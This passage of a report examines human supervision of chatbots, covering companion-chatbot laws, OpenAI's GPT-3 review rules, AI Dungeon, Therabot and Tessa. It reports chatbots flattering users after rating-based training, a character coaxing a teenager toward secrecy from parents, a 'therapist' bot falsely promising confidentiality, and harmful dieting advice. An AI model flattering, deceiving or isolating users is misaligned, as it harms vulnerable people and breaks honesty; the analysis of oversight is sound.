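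A small weight on approval can be enough to change which reply wins. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 70% of the total and users' ratings for 30%, the totals are

honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training now favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers honesty.

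A thumbs-up also records only how someone felt about one reply at the time, and a user can enjoy every flattering reply but still end up worse off. In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

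These accounts concern ChatGPT, and Character.AI may train its models differently. But any company that trains a companion chatbot on user ratings faces the same difficulty, probably more severely, because warmth is much of what its users want.

### Safeguards that weaken over time

OpenAI described a related problem in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that broke its safety rules. The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and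 deceived adults.

The rule of three offers no reassurance here unless the test conversations are also long, because a developer can learn almost nothing about the 500th reply from 10,000 clean answers to opening messages. Testing 10,000 conversations of 500 replies each would require five million replies, and a person or program would have to judge each one in light of the conversation before it.

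### What a reviewer would have to read

Suppose a character tells a teenager "You can always talk to me" on Monday, "I wish your parents understood you like I do" on Wednesday and "We don't have to tell them everything" on Friday. Together, these messages draw the teenager away from the family, but a toxicity classifier would pass all three, and a person who saw only one might pass it too. This is a week-long version of the yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot goes along with something harmful.

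Sampling individual messages would therefore miss much of the problem. A 1% sample of a 1,000-message conversation contains about ten messages, probably far apart. Reading the whole conversation at ten seconds per message would take nearly three hours. Software can select which conversations to read in full. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. Such scores help only if the software detects gradual changes with few obvious signs.

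Reading these conversations also has drawbacks for the people in them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a "therapist" character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," although the company was storing the chats. Users who know that staff may read their messages could also become less willing to mention suicidal thoughts, which would make those thoughts harder for reviewers to detect.

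In August 2025 OpenAI said it sent conversations to human reviewers when its systems detected a user planning to harm others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it wanted to respect users' privacy. This compromise is defensible, but it relies heavily on the chatbot in conversations where its safeguards may have weakened.

Stored conversations can also reach people who have nothing to do with safety. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's chats, which covers more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. According to Constantin, the data includes sexual conversations, chats about self-harm with "therapist" characters, and users' IP addresses and risk scores. The states say the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. That policy had told users the company did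 not sell personal information for money.

Deleting every chat immediately would prevent such a sale, but it would also make later review impossible and leave a bereaved family without evidence. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only the conversations it needs for a safety investigation, deleting them after a fixed time, and barring any other use.

### The laws in California and New York

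California and New York passed laws in 2026 that restrict what companion chatbots may do with minors. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September, and New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October. The comparison below uses the bill texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
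|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 July 2027 for the main duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Memory | Off unless a parent changes it; looser rules from age 16 | No health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before |
| Time | One hour per session and two per day unless a parent changes it | No limit |
| Flattery | None out of proportion to the context | None |
| Relationships | No romantic interest or claims of a special bond | No suggestion of a personal or professional relationship |
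| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |

Both laws also target sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and secrecy. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour. New York prohibits providing a design feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a user, so the New York law's effect will depend largely on whether courts treat a single compliment as the product of a design feature.

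In California, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. Operators must also keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, and may not sell children's personal information. These last two duties also begin in July 2027, long after the planned sale of Character.AI.

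An independent auditor must check an operator's compliance every two years from 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's buyer will probably fall below that threshold, so the service may not be audited for years, even though its failures were a major reason for such laws.

Neither law requires a person to approve messages or watch conversations. California's law comes closest by letting parents control time and memory and by having them notified in some emergencies, but only if the operator first recognises the danger.

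Neither law requires Character.AI's own ban on chat for teenagers. A new owner could bring the chat back as long as it removed the prohibited features and followed the other rules.

### The case for restriction

Limits on time and memory work even when nobody notices that a conversation has gone wrong. A child who stops after an hour gives the model fewer opportunities to fail. If the next conversation starts without the old one, the model also has no earlier mistakes to build on. For the same reason, Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation when a task goes badly. The bill texts include no reason for setting the limits at one hour or twelve. An hour is long enough for a hundred messages or more, so these rules only reduce the problem.

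Bans on romance and on claims to be human address attachment, which a filter for offensive language would not. Levy reports that the head of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. The group had helped develop the bill, so its praise is not independent evidence. Character.AI's admission that content controls might not be enough is more persuasive, because the company had a commercial reason to argue the opposite.

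### Objections: lost benefits, age checks and breadth

Character.AI's ban may deprive some teenagers of something they value. Common Sense Media itself says that Character.AI may help with loneliness, and mentions at least two studies that found some promise in companion chatbots, though it considers the evidence weak. Losing a companion suddenly could also be dangerous. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at Berkeley asked California for a public warning before the ban took effect. The company replied that it was phasing in the change and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The danger of sudden loss is a good argument for withdrawing access gradually, but a weak one for letting a dependence continue. Teenagers could also move to a service with fewer safeguards.

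To restrict minors, the operator must know which users are minors. techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the company's age model uses the types of characters a person chats with, among other information. Suppose such a model correctly identifies 90% of two million minors and wrongly flags 5% of 18 million adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. Those adults would then have to prove their age, which would create another store of sensitive data.

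New York's law tries to limit the privacy users lose through age checks. Until more detailed rules are in force, operators must offer at least one method that avoids government identification or preserves anonymity, and must delete the information immediately after the check. They cannot just accept a user's word that they are an adult. In California, an operator can avoid checking ages by giving everyone most of the protections for children, but this also restricts adults.

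The objection about breadth is stronger in New York. Its law covers any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service, research and technical tools that cannot discuss other subjects, as well as internal business use. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover tutoring and accessibility tools. The exemptions in the final text would not apply to a tutoring chatbot that can discuss any subject. If a pupil mentioned having dyslexia last week, the chatbot could not use that information today. Levy quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

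The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) took a broader approach. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. The governor vetoed it in 2025 over concern that it could amount to a complete ban. That concern was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce almost any sentence with some low probability.

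New York's limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about medicines on Wednesday, the earlier message is the best reason to treat the question as an emergency. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception. An operator that used Monday's message to protect the teenager could therefore be breaking New York's law.

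## Developers who required human supervision: GPT-3 and EleutherAI

In some respects, AI developers once set stricter conditions for chatbots than California and New York do now. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI decided case by case who could build products on GPT-3, and it did not allow chatbots meant to talk about anything. It could enforce these rules but later dropped most of them. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that gave its models away, told people not to put them in front of the public without supervision, but it never had a way to enforce this.

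### Review before launch

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 through an API, which let their programs send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers instead of publishing it, and said one reason was that it could then withdraw access from anyone whose application proved harmful.

Under OpenAI's September 2020 rules, no application could go live until the company had reviewed it. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the developer would deal with misuse. It considered applications that produce large amounts of text from any prompt especially easy to misuse. It listed seven kinds of constraint that could make them safer, including content filters, limits on length or topic, active monitoring and a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the process and can intervene.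 Human approval therefore improved an application's chances of passing review but was not a general requirement.

*Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) told developers that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. Narrow applications were unlikely to be rejected. For example, according to the book, OpenAI's guidelines suggested that a program that answered questions only from a file supplied by its developer was "almost-always approvable".

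In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks about building an open-ended conversational AI and is told it isn't allowed, because people might become attached to it, misuse it or steer it into areas such as medical and legal advice. Users' attachment to chatbots later became central to the lawsuits against Character.AI.

Some developers resented these limits. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, that OpenAI had changed the rules when the developer's product was half finished. The developer argued that false statements by a character in a game have no effect on real life, and suspected that OpenAI banned romantic replies only to avoid bad publicity. Another had built a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when the developer asked whether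 it was racist to use a certain racist word, it said no, and it gave the same answer to every variation of the question.

OpenAI was particularly strict about social media. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). People could still post GPT-3's writing themselves, but OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, which probably dates from 2022, required them to review each text before sharing it, or during the broadcast if they were streaming.

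AI21, another company that sells access to language models, had a similar rule in 2024. Under AI21's *Responsible use*, no bot could post automatically where more than 100 people might see the result, so a person had to check every tweet. A customer-service bot could talk to any number of people as long as each conversation was separate. Tay and Grok would both have broken this rule, but a companion chatbot would not, even though private conversations can do serious harm.

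### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the Utah startup Latitude, was extremely open-ended. The player typed what a character did, and the model wrote what happened next. OpenAI allowed it anyway and used it in marketing. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most of its customers, but not Latitude, to use its content filters.

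In spring 2021 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had caught players getting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children, and it told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says it learned of such stories itself and approached OpenAI. In *OpenAI and Filters*, the company recalls having to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which was too restrictive for a game with fantasy violence. It built its own. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, and the first version automatically banned some people who had done nothing wrong.

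OpenAI also required Latitude to have people read players' stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that staff reviewed what the filter had flagged. A player who found a security flaw that exposed every story examined 188,000 adventures written over four days in April and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them. Sexual stories about adults were allowed and popular, so moderators could not tell from the words alone which stories broke the rules. Reading those roughly 58,000 stories at one minute each would have taken a moderator more than 970 hours.

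The moderators also had to work out who was responsible for a story. Within months of the game's launch in December 2019, players reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes by itself. In 2021 community members found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's base model had the same problem. Latitude had therefore banned some players for passages they had not written.

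Human review also created a privacy risk. In May 2021 about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling data for OpenAI. Some of that data came from AI Dungeon, and OpenAI had passed it on without Latitude's knowledge.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. That month it also agreed with OpenAI on a filter with fewer false alarms, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, and it later switched to another main supplier. Nobody at the company now reviews private games. Instead, AI Dungeon generates several responses to each message, so if the filter rejects one, the player can receive another.

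### Project December

Project December never went through OpenAI's review. Its creator, the game designer Jason Rohrer, launched it in the summer of 2020 with a borrowed login for GPT-3's test programme, as Fagone (2021) reports in *The Jessica Simulation*. Users could chat with ready-made characters or create their own from a short description and a sample of the character's speech.

Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used it to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The first conversation lasted ten hours, and shorter ones followed over several months. The chatbot made mistakes, such as calling one of her sisters "our daughter", but Barbeau corrected them and carried on. He felt calmer afterwards and partly credited the chatbot. Another of her sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve and wondered what would happen to people like Barbeau if the service disappeared.

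After Fagone's article appeared in July 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, which drew the company's attention to the service. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that OpenAI wanted all conversations recorded and suspicious ones flagged. Rohrer considered this a gross violation of users' privacy and refused. At the start of September, OpenAI told Rohrer that it was ending the service's access to GPT-3, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021).

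According to Rohrer, OpenAI feared that a chatbot might encourage a depressed user to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. Rohrer called it laughable that these chatbots could be dangerous. The later lawsuits against Character.AI make OpenAI's fear about suicide look reasonable, even though the cases settled without a finding. But the monitoring tool OpenAI demanded was automated, so it would not have provided human supervision unless someone read what it flagged.

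Before the cut-off, Rohrer's Project December was already connected to GPT-J, a free alternative to GPT-3 that OpenAI did not control.

### Advice attached to a download

EleutherAI, which released GPT-J in 2021, publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. EleutherAI gives its advice on supervision in model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. In the GPT-J card, it notes that the model may produce offensive text without warning and recommends that a person curate or filter the output before releasing it.

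EleutherAI used stronger words for its next large model, released in February 2022. The *GPT-NeoX-20B* card states that the model "cannot be used for human-facing interactions without supervision". It also recommends curating the output before anyone reads it and telling readers that a machine wrote it. This caution made sense because the base model's training data included profanity and lewd text, and Gehman and colleagues had found that similar models could produce offensive text even from harmless prompts.

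But "cannot" has no legal force here. EleutherAI released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it and does not require supervision. In the model card, EleutherAI permits people to deploy adapted versions under that licence and asks them to assess the risks themselves. In its release note, EleutherAI (2022) only advised against using the model in a product "without careful consideration".

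A stricter licence would have given EleutherAI grounds to sue violators, but it would have had to find them first. Once someone has downloaded the weights, EleutherAI cannot see the prompts or replies, and it cannot take the copy back. The model's page has recorded 878,866 downloads in one month. Many were probably automated, and nobody knows how many of the copies were used to answer the public.

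OpenAI could see every request and cut off any customer, but only for its own model. If its rules were much stricter than those of other suppliers, developers could move to a model with no supervision. In 2021, switching to a free model meant using one weaker than GPT-3. A single company's rules become less effective as the free models improve.

### The argument for supervision

IEEE Spectrum's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Speaks! (Kindly Disregard Toxic Language)* quotes Janelle Shane, an AI blogger who had early access to GPT-3, on an essay about Ethiopia by PhilosopherAI, an app built on GPT-3. Shane wrote that without human supervision nothing could stop such an app from saying "problematic stuff" to its users, that letting it do so was unacceptable, and that sometimes the right decision was not to build the app. Christine Maroti, an engineer at the translation company Unbabel, argued in insideHPC's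 *Why Humans Still Need to be Involved in Language-Based AI* that most practical uses of AI still needed people in the loop because machines misjudge context.

Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen, who also wrote for the text-generation company Arria, suggested a more limited role for human reviewers. In *Finding creative solutions to detect mistakes in neural-NLG narratives*, Reiter (2021) noted that texts longer than 10 to 20 words could contain many factual errors, and suggested that a system that detected a flawed text could try again or ask a person to fix it. This would need far fewer reviewers than approving every text, but they would see only the errors the system detected. In *Why neural language models don't work well in NLG*, Reiter also argued that invented facts made neural language models much less useful for turning data into reports.

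The general argument for supervision runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which open-ended text can go wrong.
2. Some of those failures do serious harm.
3. A person can recognise a bad reply that nobody foresaw, whereas a filter or test detects only the kinds of failure its developers prepared it for.
4. A person should therefore check the text before it can do harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Dinan and colleagues describe their own safety tests as initial checks that can reveal particular errors but never prove there are none.

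The second is true of some products and not of others, and this affects whether approval is worth its cost. At $25 an hour and 30 seconds per reply, approving one reply costs about 21 cents. If a proportion p of replies are harmful and the reviewer catches a proportion r of those, preventing one harmful reply costs

$0.21 / (p × r)

If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful replies and one reply in 1,000 is harmful, each prevented failure costs about $260. That rises to $2,600 if one in 10,000 is harmful, and to about $260,000 if one in a million is. Even $260,000 may be worth paying to prevent a death, but no company would pay it to prevent an insult. Because the cost per prevented failure rises as models improve, a review requirement that was sensible for GPT-3 could be wasteful for a better model doing the same job.

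The third premise is the weakest, because a reviewer who spots abuse at a glance may still miss a false statement in a fluent report. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers succeed.

Dinan and colleagues do not make human approval a general condition of release. They judge safety by whether users, developers and the technology can together anticipate new threats, rather than by "the absence of risk". Their framework for deciding whether and how to release a model draws on a design method in which researchers consider who will be affected and what those people value, survey and interview them, and examine how the technology helps or hinders those values. Researchers also keep learning after the release.

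The framework does not settle the hardest cases. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful, and observe that the verdict would depend on the ethical system applied. They mention a technique called a value dam, which rules out any feature that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. A value dam might well have excluded simulations of the dead from Project December, including the one that Barbeau found helpful.

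### The argument for wide release

OpenAI came to emphasise a different approach, in which a company releases a model in stages, watches what happens and corrects the problems it finds. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), it argued that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

OpenAI's best evidence for human supervision was that it had wrongly predicted how people would misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people and groups it stopped had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A trial with longer outputs showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Without real customers,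 OpenAI might have kept the length limits and missed the spam.

The rule of three also supports this argument, because even a long trial without a failure cannot exclude rare failures. These appear only under heavy use, and prior approval keeps usage low.

But prior approval also reveals failures, because each reply a reviewer rejects is a recorded failure that no user received. Under wide release, finding a failure is only useful if someone acts on it. AI Dungeon's players were posting about sexual scenes with children within months of its launch, more than a year before OpenAI's monitoring led to a crackdown. Most of OpenAI's examples also concern deliberate misuse. They are weaker evidence about users who ask an innocent question and receive a dangerous answer, because those users may not know they have anything to report.

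A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring approval while a product is new or where mistakes are severe, then relaxing the requirement once it has seen enough clean results. OpenAI did something like this when it began with private trials and small groups of customers.

### How the rules loosened

OpenAI relaxed its controls in several steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | No more waiting list for GPT-3 |
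| 25 October 2022 | Developers who follow the policies need not wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers need not register their applications |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |

OpenAI (2021) said it ended the waiting list because of progress with its safeguards. It said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods instead of requiring registration. This change replaced review before launch with review after launch. It happened before ChatGPT, so the chatbot's success cannot have been the reason.

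Three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI itself released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would talk to the public about almost anything. An account quoted by Willison describes the launch as so low-key that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Some who did bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

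ChatGPT was safer than the original GPT-3 because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. But total harm depends on the number of replies as well as the failure rate. A model that fails a tenth as often but sends a hundred times as many replies produces ten times as many failures.

### What developers still require

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still require human involvement in two cases. Customers may not provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also may not automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment, credit, medicine and law enforcement without human review. The policies do not define "appropriate", so it could mean that the professional approves each answer or only helps to design the product.

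The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 was more specific. A business that used Anthropic's models to give consumers advice in high-risk fields such as law, health care and finance had to have a qualified professional review the content before it went out, and had to disclose that it was using AI. A chatbot that answers health questions instantly could hardly comply with this requirement for prior approval. Neither company's professional-review rule covers ordinary conversation with a companion chatbot.

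Databricks, a data company through which businesses can use OpenAI's models, still has part of the old limit on open-ended chat. In its *OpenAI mitigation requirements*, it tells customers to restrict chat applications to particular topics or sources, so that users cannot ask for anything they like.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers have a person check outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields and for computer code. It adds that reviewers should know the system's limitations and have any information they need to verify its output, which partly addresses the worry about fluent errors.

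OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* similarly tells ChatGPT users to keep a human in the loop for important work and double-check critical facts. That works for an employee who checks a draft before sending it to a client. But when the reply is meant only for the user, the human in the loop is the person who needs protection, like the participant who asked Siri about drinking alcohol while taking OxyContin.

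## A therapy chatbot whose messages staff reviewed: the Therabot trial

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies call for a qualified professional when a model gives medical advice, but they give little detail about what that involves over weeks of conversation with people who are unwell. Researchers at Dartmouth College tried this with Therabot, a chatbot that gives psychotherapy by text, and staff read everything it wrote. Their study was the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025.

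### Three attempts at training a therapist

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began developing Therabot in 2019. They trained the first version on conversations from online peer-support groups. When the researchers told it they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it wanted its life to be over and wasn't sure it wanted to get out of bed, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*. The model had learned this pattern from the forums, where people often respond to someone's despair by describing their own. The researchers trained the second version on transcripts of educational therapy videos. It said "Mm hmm, go on", and by about the fifth question it had usually traced the user's problems to a parent.

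For the third version, the team wrote its own training data. More than 100 people spent about 100,000 hours on the project, much of it writing imagined conversations between therapists and patients. These used cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Valley News (2026) reports that the team trained its own model from scratch, but Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the versions in the trial were Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models, with further training on the team's dialogues.

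This training also covered how to respond to affection, which several users expressed. If someone says "I love you", Therabot is supposed to ask what makes the person feel that way, much as a therapist would, rather than return the feeling as a companion chatbot might.

### What happened in a crisis

Classifiers use people's messages to estimate their risk of suicide, self-harm, violence, substance use and dangerous eating behaviour. They also try to distinguish a plan to die soon from thoughts of death without intention to act, which are common among psychiatric patients. When the software detects a high risk, a red button flashes in the app and offers a direct connection to the emergency services, the 988 suicide and crisis line or a text line. The software also pages the research team, and someone calls or texts the user.

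Therabot continues the conversation in the meantime. Jacobson reasons that a person in crisis may refuse all other help, so ending the chat could remove the only help they accept. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, compared this with Character.AI, which stopped the conversation when users typed particular words. A sentence from a sample Therabot conversation, about feeling overwhelmed and not wanting to be here, triggered Therabot's safeguard but not Character.AI's. Therabot's sensitivity also causes some false alarms, when a user mentions death but is in no danger.

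### The trial and its results

The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, with many people in more than one group. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot and the other 104 to an eight-week waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for the first four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for the next four.

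The main measure of depression was a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the paper, gives these average changes.

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

Clinicians regard a fall of at least 5 points as meaningful for a patient. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but people on the waiting list also improved, so a little over half of the users' four-week improvement can be credited to Therabot. News reports often quoted a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure covers only the Therabot group, so it includes improvement that would probably have happened anyway.

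For anxiety, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For concerns about weight, it was 0.82 and then 0.63. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large, but these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for weight concerns after eight weeks runs from 0.07 to 1.18, so the true effect could be negligible or very large, or anywhere in between. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the participants with weight concerns were at risk of an eating disorder but had not developed one. The result is therefore evidence about prevention.

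A waiting list is also a weak comparison. John Torous, a digital psychiatry specialist who was not involved in the trial, told The New York Times that ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have had similar effects. Participants knew which group they were in, and about a quarter were receiving other treatment. Jacobson replied that most people with mental health problems get no treatment, so comparing Therabot with none was reasonable. That comparison does reflect many people's situation, but it can't show that Therabot's therapeutic training caused the improvement.

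In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone, which allows a direct comparison of the two chatbots. But with about 60 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the difference between two competent chatbots may well be smaller.

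### Before or after sending?

Accounts of the trial differ on when staff read Therabot's replies. According to The Star, which reprinted the New York Times article, a person reviewed every message before the user received it. But The Mental Elf describes the paper's procedure as supervision by trained staff after messages were sent ("post-transmission"). If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time.

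The second version is almost certainly right, because staff had to correct inappropriate replies 13 times, which would have been unnecessary if a reviewer had stopped those replies before they were sent. Staff therefore monitored every conversation live, with follow-up by phone or text. Participants could get an immediate answer in the middle of the night, when many of them wanted one, but they could also read a bad answer before staff did.

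Staff corrected medical advice, among other things. A follow-up message is a good remedy if the user has not yet acted on the advice, but a correction in "near real time" may come too late if the advice is about a dose someone is about to take.

Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. In these cases staff were responding to what users said, and Therabot may have handled some of the conversations well, so the two figures can't be added together to get 28 chatbot failures.

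### What 13 corrections can and can't show

About 95% of the 106 people with access used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each. That makes about 26,000 user messages, so the 13 corrections amount to one for every 2,000. If Therabot sent one reply per message, about 0.05% of its replies needed correcting. If the faults were independent, 13 corrections would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1,200 to one in 3,800.

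If each correction went to a different participant, about one user in eight received a reply that staff felt they had to correct. At the same rate, a service with a million users who each sent as many messages as the trial's participants would need about 130,000 corrections.

If the corrections were justified, there were at least 13 faults, and probably more, because staff corrected only those they noticed and considered serious enough to contact someone about. A dull reply, or one that gently encouraged a user to keep avoiding a feared situation, could be poor therapy without prompting a phone call.

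An earlier evaluation suggests how much this threshold matters. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, over 90% of replies from earlier versions of Therabot met therapeutic best practice more than two years before the trial's results came out. The trial version was presumably better, but if even 1% of its replies had fallen short, that would have been about 260 replies, twenty times as many as staff corrected.

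Two reviewers working separately could have estimated how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds ten faults and the other finds eight, including five of the same ones. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, so the second probably finds about half of all faults. That suggests a total of 16, and since the two found 13 between them, they missed about three. This estimate is too low if some faults are so subtle that both reviewers tend to overlook them.

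The trial's good results are also limited to supervised use. Staff read the messages of everyone who used Therabot, so the trial cannot show what the chatbot would have done without supervision. Nobody knows whether the 15 safety cases would have ended badly if staff had not called. The calls may also have helped people feel better, and participants may have written differently because they knew researchers were reading.

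A trial could randomly assign some users to a version without review, but leaving suicidal people unmonitored would be hard to justify. Even if nobody came to serious harm, a trial of this size would provide little evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, no serious harm among 106 people would only show that the true rate was below about 3%.

### Tessa and Koko

Two American services criticized in 2023 supervised their chatbots very differently. The National Eating Disorders Association, a charity that was closing its telephone helpline, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about eating and body image. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The charity took Tessa offline.

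Such advice is common on dieting websites, and a toxicity filter would not catch it. But it is dangerous for people with eating disorders. A reviewer who knew the audience would have stopped it, but no one was approving Tessa's replies.

Tessa originally gave only scripted answers, and its developers tested that version in a randomised trial with 700 women. Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI, so the trial was no longer good evidence about the chatbot people were using. The charity said it had not approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. Therabot's trial evidence could become outdated in the same way, since its developers keep moving to newer underlying models. Jacobson says that keeping the training data constant keeps its behaviour similar across models, which is plausible, but each new version still needs testing.

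Koko, an online peer-support service, used prior approval. Its volunteers could ask GPT-3 to draft a reply to someone in distress, then send it, edit it or throw it away. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that about 4,000 people had received support this way, in some 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved. Prior approval usually slows a chatbot down, but here the alternative was a volunteer writing the whole reply, so using GPT-3 saved time.

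Morris also wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them, and Koko withdrew the feature. Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their informed consent. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that users had known about it. Having a reviewer check that a message is safe and kind does not replace the recipient's consent.

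### When could the supervisors step back?

Dartmouth quotes Heinz as saying that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, where it could encounter a very wide range of dangerous situations. Heinz thinks such a chatbot is both effective and risky because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". Supervisors therefore have to be ready to step in immediately if the patient's condition or the chatbot's reply creates a danger.

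In *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI autonomy in therapy gradually, comparing this to the development of self-driving cars. At first, AI only assists a therapist, for example by drafting session notes. It then collaborates by suggesting treatment or replies that the therapist checks and adapts. It delivers therapy by itself only in the final stage.

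Koko's drafting tool fits the middle stage fairly well, though its reviewers were volunteers instead of therapists. Therabot is harder to place because it conducted whole conversations alone, as in the final stage, but its supervision was closer to that of the middle stage. Its supervisors could often act only after the user had read a reply, unlike a safety driver in a self-driving car, who can brake before a collision.

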